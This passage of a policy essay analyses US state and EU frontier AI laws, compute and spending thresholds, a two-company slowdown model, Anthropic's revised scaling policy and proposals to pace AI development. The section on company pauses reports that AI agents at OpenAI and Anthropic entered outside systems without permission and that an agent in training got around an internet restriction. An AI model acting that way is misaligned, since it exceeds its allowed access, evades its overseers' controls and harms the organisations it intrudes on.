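- If a model keeps learning after its release, does everything it does count as training?
- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, does the law cover a new model that uses the design but needs little compute?

Legislators could answer all of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI rules for two Washington research centres, compare this kind of avoidance to one in American banking. Banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones.

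*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains the advantages of using compute as a measure. Outsiders can check it, and using more of it tends to produce a more capable model. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so it can be a poor measure of the danger that legislators had in mind.

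Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers to ask for information than for deciding which models are dangerous. Even as a first filter, a fixed compute threshold gradually covers more models than its drafters expected. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

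### Supervising the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI law to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and legislators could use spending on compute instead. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Legislators are also more used to judging budgets than training methods.

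Their main reason is that some dangers come from how a company behaves, whatever model it has. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a system as dangerous as one large model by running dozens of small models together, each below a compute threshold.

American regulators approve each drug individually because a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier through anything its maker does later. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by mismanaging its business, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since a widely used AI system constantly faces new attacks and somebody has to keep defending it.

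Supervising the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers often adjust, combine and extend existing models, and a law that required a full report after every small change would be unworkable. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities it had found in its models, and report major decisions in between.

The two leave room for other laws alongside company-based rules, including laws on particular uses and on narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. They point out that identity fraud and many other harmful uses are already crimes. They take no position on how strict the company-based rules should be. A covered company might only have to publish information, or it might face constant inspection like a nuclear plant.

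A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the tactic to be especially easy to notice in an industry where only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

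A harder problem is that a trigger based on research spending still depends on a definition of the technology. A drug company may spend billions on research, so the law has to specify which research counts. The proposal's sample wording covers work on models intended to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" about as well as a typical person or better. Accountants would have to decide how much of the price of a chip bought for both research and customer service to include in the total. These questions are more familiar than how to count a failed training run, but lawyers could argue about them too.

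### A cheap model that matches last year's frontier

Suppose a company with 40 employees trains a model that performs as well as the best models of a year ago. The company has $20 million in annual revenue and spends $80 million a year on research. Training took 3 × 10^25 operations and cost only $15 million, partly because the model learned from a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. The table shows which triggers would apply to the company.

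| Trigger | Does it catch the company? |
|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | No |
| More than 10^25 training operations | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | No |
| Research spending above $1 billion | No |
| Ability equal to today's best models | No |
| Ability above a fixed level of danger | Yes, if last year's best models were above that level and somebody tests this one |
| A regulated use, such as screening job applicants | Only when someone uses the model that way, and the duty may fall on the user |

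The two tests of ability give different answers because "frontier" has two senses, which Toner and Fist distinguish. It can mean the most advanced models at a given time, a group that changes every few months, or every model above some level of risk, a group that only grows. Toner and Fist prefer the first sense because governments understand the newest models least. But if last year's best models could help a novice make a weapon, this company's model probably could too, even though it is no longer among the most advanced.

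A fixed level of danger seems the most sensible trigger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Experts also disagree about how to measure some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive users. Legislators could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring tests from every developer above a low compute threshold and reserving the strict duties for models that do badly. A small company would then have to pay for tests, but for little else if its model turned out to be harmless.

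Legislators have twice removed wording that might have covered this company. According to Bullock and colleagues, the version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 included models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced this clause with the $100 million minimum cost. This kept the bill from covering models that had become cheap to train, but it also left out cheap models that were capable enough to be covered by the earlier clause. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them.

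### What the laws require

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to align it with California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The table compares these laws with SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as they stood in December 2026.

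| Law | Trigger | Who is bound | Main duties | Maximum penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a costly modification of such a model | The model's developer | Safety plan; reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or over $500 million in damage | Damages sought by the Attorney General | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | All: reports on new models, and on incidents within 15 days. Large: a published safety framework | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 2026 |
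| RAISE Act, New York | Same as SB 53 | Same, except university research | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must file ownership details | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developers | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Same as New York's | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
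| AI Act, European Union | Certain uses; general-purpose models; extra duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Companies that provide models or systems in the EU, and some users | Bans and controls on uses; documentation for general-purpose models; testing, risk reduction and security for the most capable | General-purpose models: 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Banned uses: 7% or €35 million | Bans February 2025; models August 2025; high-risk uses from December 2027 |

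All three state laws are hybrids that regulate by both model and company. A developer is covered if it trains a large enough model, and its revenue determines whether it has the heavier duties. Revenue includes that of companies under common control, so a business can't avoid those duties by splitting itself into smaller companies. Many of the heavier duties concern the company's conduct, as Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. For example, the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to explain how it protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

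The laws only partly specify how to count compute. The total includes the first run and later stages of training, but the definition doesn't mention failed runs or the compute used to generate training data. California also lets each large developer set its own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report, provided it explains them. This avoids a clumsy legal definition, but a company could choose criteria that rarely require it to report anything.

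None of the state laws specifies how safe a model must be. A large developer writes its own safety framework and breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. A company that promises little therefore faces less risk of enforcement by the Attorney General than one that makes strict promises, though customers and journalists may notice the difference. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care.

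Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. In the version of SB 315 published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with sensitive parts removed. These audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they don't require the framework to be good.

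Smaller developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers. The imaginary company with 40 employees could therefore train a much bigger model next year, fail to report an incident and pay no penalty under these laws.

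The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could therefore learn that criminals had copied its most powerful model and have no duty under these provisions to tell the state until someone was hurt, and the state would lose time it could have used to respond.

The laws do not cover some developers at all. New York and Illinois define the persons they cover as private individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory would have no duties. New York State Senate (2026) materials on the RAISE amendments also show an exception for accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. Few universities can afford to train a model of this size, but the exception depends on who does the work, not on how dangerous it is.

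State penalties are much smaller than those in Europe. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue. Under the AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The state fines probably influence large developers mainly through bad publicity.

The AI Act combines rules about uses with rules about models. It bans some uses, such as systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and regulates "high-risk" uses, such as those in hiring. It also places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. If a bank buys a chatbot, the bank may therefore have duties because of how it uses the chatbot, and the company that trained the model may have duties as its provider.

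Europe's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one and more flexible. A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it used less compute. The small company would exceed the threshold but could argue that its model was a year behind the most advanced ones. The Commission can also change the threshold, whereas in California a state department reviews the definitions every year and can only recommend changes to the legislature. Europe can therefore respond better to the ageing that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, provided the Commission has enough experts to notice when its threshold is out of date.

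### Smaller developers and a four-month gap

A company threshold works best if dangerous abilities stay with large companies for a long time. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. California's legislature took almost nine months to pass SB 53, and the state reviews the law's definitions only once a year. If a closed model showed a dangerous new ability just after a review, an open-weight model might well have the same ability before the next one.

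The estimate is only a rough measure of what company thresholds miss, because some open-weight developers are large companies that the laws cover, and a particular dangerous ability might spread faster or slower than ability in general. Who released an open-weight model matters less once people have copied it, because they can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards and ignore the promises in its developer's safety framework.

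California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need more laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan think company-based rules will still be necessary if dangerous abilities spread widely, but may not be enough, and they admit that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.

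Supporters of thresholds reply that the few officials who understand frontier AI should concentrate on the largest developers, and that small firms should be free to experiment. Fixed costs also burden small firms far more than large ones. A $500,000 audit would take 2.5% of revenue at the company with 40 employees, but 0.1% at a company with $500 million in revenue.

This is a good reply as long as new dangers appear first in the largest companies' models. By supervising those companies, governments can then warn everyone else about what cheaper models will soon be able to do. Four months' warning may be enough for software companies to fix a security flaw that a new model has found, but it is much too short for Congress to pass a law. Congress has spent years discussing mandatory DNA screening without passing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend large investments to protect critical infrastructure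 from dangerous models that are widely available, and these would be more useful if governments made them before the warning came.

### Rules about uses only

Some people would avoid choosing a threshold by regulating only what people do with AI. Developers could then experiment without licences or technical standards, and the rules wouldn't go out of date whenever training methods changed. A rule against unfair hiring would apply equally to an expensive model, a cheap one and a simple spreadsheet. Officials who already supervise hospitals or banks could enforce the rules in their own fields. In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 partly because it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

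Regulating uses seems the right approach for many everyday harms. A model that discriminates against job applicants does so when an employer uses it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. For this reason, Maldonado recommends keeping laws on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data separate from frontier AI laws. Toner and Fist note that many of AI's harms don't come mainly from the most advanced systems, so a law about frontier models would do little to prevent them.

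The approach works much less well for catastrophic risks. Someone planning to make a biological weapon is already breaking the law, and another rule against using AI to do it is unlikely to deter them. Other dangers arise before a model has any customers, for example if a thief copies it or it escapes its developer's control during testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and may be the first people it harms.

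Rules about uses can also burden many more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected a person's access to jobs, loans, health care and certain other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business could have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses from some of its duties, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that a rule about uses may affect thousands of companies, compared with perhaps ten for a rule about frontier developers.

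Colorado's experience suggests that such laws are also hard to keep. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements.

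### Registering models and developers

In a 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national registry for large AI models. The law would bar companies from selling, buying or using an unregistered model. Toner and Fist consider such a registry a promising first step, because governments did not yet know enough to impose detailed safety standards.

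A registry could record a model's training compute, basic facts about its design and data, its test results and the developer's safety practices. The regulator would decide what to publish, since some of this information could help competitors or thieves. Running the registry would give officials experience of the technology, which they would need if stricter rules became necessary. They would learn less than nuclear inspectors would have under the 1946 plan, but a registry would cost far less and not give the government an interest in promoting the technology.

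New York and Illinois have adopted a similar requirement for companies. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement about its owners, offices and contacts. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed and charge them fees to cover the cost of administering the law. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes.

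These lists will publicly identify the large developers, most of which are already well known. They don't have to include each model, and they omit smaller developers, about whom governments know least. The AI Act is closer to Hadfield's proposal because companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

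Registration could reasonably apply to many more developers than audits do, because filling in a form costs little. If a state required it for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a company with 40 employees would have to describe its model but not pay for an audit. Officials would know whom to warn about a newly found danger. They would still miss models below the threshold and developers that ignored the law, and they couldn't tell from a form alone whether the answers were true.

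### Congress and the states

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Nor had it passed a statute to pre-empt (override) state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off certain federal broadband funds to states with laws his administration considered "onerous".

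The White House has also opposed individual bills. Utah's HB 286 used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, and a House committee approved it without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed to let state laws stand if they protect people more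 than the federal law does, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because companies may struggle to follow different definitions in every state, and small companies may leave some states. His concern is reasonable in general but weaker for frontier AI, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because the most advanced developers operate across the country.

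A federal law could still cover a developer that avoids those three states. But if it also stopped states from going further, only Congress could respond when a cheaper model became dangerous. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to a proposal to override state laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". Three years is nine times Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, and the sponsors of the federal bill will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

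## Slowing frontier AI, by one company or by all

The new state laws on frontier AI don't limit how fast a developer may improve its models. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, and some of their chief executives, said such a limit might become necessary. Many added that no company could slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

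### Two companies and one shared danger

Suppose two AI companies share a market worth $100 billion. If both slow down, or both carry on at full speed, each gets half. If only one slows down, it keeps $20 billion and its rival takes $80 billion. Each company that carries on adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each company $200 billion. The table shows what each company can expect to earn, in billions of dollars, after subtracting its average loss from a catastrophe.

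| | Company B slows down | Company B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 0, B: 60 |
| **Company A carries on** | A: 60, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 10 |

A company that does not slow down gains $30 billion in sales and loses $20 billion through the extra risk, whatever its rival does. So neither slows down, and each earns $10 billion, although each could have earned $50 billion if both had slowed down.

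A binding rule can change this by fining any company that carries on. The fine must exceed $10 billion if inspectors catch every violation, and $40 billion if they catch only one in four. The new state laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million, which would make no difference to a company facing this choice.

Sometimes a company has reason to slow down without any rule. If company A is so far ahead that slowing down alone would cost it only $10 billion in sales, it still gains overall, because it avoids $20 billion in expected losses. It may also slow down if it thinks company B might copy it. Suppose that if A carries on, B will too, and A will earn $10 billion. If A slows down, it earns $50 billion if B follows and nothing if B doesn't, so slowing down is worthwhile if the chance that B follows is greater than one in five.

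The dilemma also depends on how much each company expects to lose from a catastrophe. If each expected to lose $400 billion instead of $200 billion, each would slow down even if the other did not. Most of the harm from a real catastrophe would fall on people who own no part of either company, so the companies' own losses understate the total harm.

For those people, one company's restraint is still valuable in this example, because it cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%. But that assumes company B becomes no more dangerous after taking most of the market. If B's contribution to the risk doubled, A's restraint would achieve nothing, and if it more than doubled, the restraint would do harm.

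### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary safety policy since 2023. In earlier versions it committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It dropped that general pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. The old pledge applied whatever other developers did, but the danger to society depends on what all of them do. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

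In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that clear evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory trials finished. Politicians had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

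Finally, Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The new policy covers both what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI systems that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and systematically test how its models behave. It would publish the results and have an outsider review them. Under its more demanding recommendation for the industry, a developer should make a strong argument that neither its own chief executive nor even a powerful state could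 use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's plan for itself mostly describes work it will do, while the industry recommendation describes how safe the result should be. Anthropic could therefore carry out its whole plan and still have a model that fell short of the recommendation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some of the current industry recommendations were commitments for Anthropic alone in the old policy.

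Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, which resemble the exceptions in the two-company example. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until it was at least as safe as they were.

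Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear. If it relies heavily on the risks that rivals already impose, its board and a separate trust must approve the report that justifies going ahead, which gives some protection against a self-serving decision. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

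Anthropic's argument is sound if other developers would be more dangerous in the company's absence. Anthropic offers some evidence that its example influences them, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. But this influence is also a reason to keep a strict pledge, because a company's restraint improves safety more when others copy it.

In the policy, Anthropic also says that developers under a credible safety regime could reach the same level of safety more easily, because they would not have to stop rivals from stealing their models. The two-company example leaves out this benefit of common rules. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments.

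### What the companies stopped on their own

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced his company to pause its model training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (both 2026) describe the pauses that summer. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported a wider pause at OpenAI in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

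| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | Until it is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the riskier tasks |
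| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

A company that has just lost control of its agents has selfish reasons to pause, because another accident could bring lawsuits or drive away customers. Most of these pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would slow down for a year because safety research had fallen behind. They do suggest a short pause need not ruin a company. In September, after OpenAI's summer pauses, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* still described OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies dominating the frontier.

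Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because no incident caused it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced it nine months after the company had said it could not commit to the industry recommendations alone. But the delay is also consistent with Anthropic having a large lead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had written in September that the company was winning the race. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore abandon them if a rival caught up.

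Incidents at more than one developer make it harder to treat OpenAI as the one reckless company that regulators need to supervise. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's had happened to it. His account is more believable because he could have used the breach to attack his main competitor. Still, incidents at a few companies don't show that all developers are equally risky, and a company that reports none may be safer or may not have looked for them.

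Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he gave Meta's decision to delay one of its own models as an example. If every developer reliably did the same, a common rule would add little. But a delay at Meta doesn't protect anyone from a rival's model, and nobody outside Meta could have required it.

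### Proposals to slow everyone

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and the backing of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

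The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. This probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, since people who disagree about the danger can agree that being able to slow down would be useful. It also makes sense to build the tools in advance, because governments could hardly invent a way to check on one another during an emergency.

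In his September essay, Amodei goes further and says that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. He wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of improvement, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

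OpenAI's response shows that imitation can work, at least for a measure that costs much less than slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way a safety practice spreads. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. Hearing this from recruits would be less likely to persuade a rival to give up billions of dollars in sales.

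On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The companies may improve their safety as a result, but no court can enforce the accord, so the choice in the two-company example is almost unchanged.

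Other proposals would stop some work altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would restrict research as well.

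On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successor, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The table compares the outline with the other proposals.

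| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Anyone trying to build superintelligence | That work, until the conditions are met |
| MIRI team's draft treaty | Countries that join, and developers within them | Dangerous AI development, including some research |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing until governments use the tools |
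| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Frontier companies, first in democracies | Improvements that outpace safety work, but not all training |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Frontier companies under American law | Early use of new models to build better ones; work on models whose abilities outpace their safety |
| Casar-Sanders bill | Developers under American law | Superintelligence |

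These proposals also differ in whether they slow research or only product releases. Elon Musk, who supported Amodei's September essay, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India. Holding back a product gives users and software companies time to prepare, but it does little about Amodei's main fear, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, because that happens inside a company before anyone else can use the model.

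### How much time a waiting period would buy

Anthropic is already trying a shorter version of Amodei's wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too short. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the new offer is closer to slowing to 85, when the driver needs to stop.

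Häggström supposes that Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability after rapid self-improvement begins. On this assumption, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would add 84 days in total, and the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would add about a year to a year and a half. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so his proposed law might add enough time by his own standard, but Anthropic's experiment would not.

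Even these figures are probably too high. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, collect data and plan the next training run, so a 90-day wait might delay the next model by only a few weeks. Restricting how a company uses its newest model slows progress most when that model does much of the research.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show how much his position depends on competition. If rivals are the only obstacle, a treaty that included them would remove it, but no treaty would resolve a disagreement about whether he can build AI safely without a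 pause.

### Whether governments would agree

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) calls bans and pauses futile because many countries would never give up abilities their adversaries were developing. He also thinks a global regulator would be unwise. He would instead rely on continuous communication between governments, professional standards and other informal norms, while making sure the United States keeps up with its adversaries.

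Governments have mostly behaved as he predicted. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the same call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. The problem in the two-company example is also harder to solve between countries, because no court can fine them.

Amodei's plan makes agreement with China more difficult. He wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing could see this much as Moscow saw the 1946 plan for nuclear energy, as an offer to make everyone safer while the United States stayed ahead.

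He could reply that the restrictions make it safer for American companies to slow down first, since China would need longer to catch up. thezvi agrees that the American lead is big enough for reasonable precautions. But the lead won't last indefinitely, and Axios notes that open-weight models from China are closing the gap. Export controls can therefore allow a limited American slowdown, but they can't replace an agreement if the slowdown has to last many years.

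There has been some progress since Thierer wrote. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Amodei applauded the channel in his November essay. The arrangement is closer to Thierer's recommendation than to a treaty, because it commits the two governments to talk but not to limit anything. It might help with a later agreement, though, since each side would learn how the other investigates accidents and how honestly it reports them.

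Thierer was also responding to a different proposal, a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei now says that a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. If he is right, the failure to agree in 2023 is weaker evidence about whether governments would agree after serious incidents. But governments might also respond to an incident by racing harder, especially if they thought the technology had military uses.

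### Inspecting research as well as chips

Inspectors can find large data centres and count the chips in them, but they can't easily find a better training method. Suppose a treaty capped the compute used to train any model, and researchers halved the compute needed for a given result every year. After three years, a developer could obey the cap and train a model that would have required eight times as much compute when the treaty began. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would restrict a growing number of smaller developers.

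Restricting research, as the MIRI team's draft treaty would, addresses this problem directly, but compliance would be much harder to check. A few people at a whiteboard might devise a new training method, so inspectors would need to know what scientists were studying in universities as well as companies. The American consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid this kind of intrusion. Controlling chips would still make forbidden research harder, because researchers usually have to test their ideas on real models.

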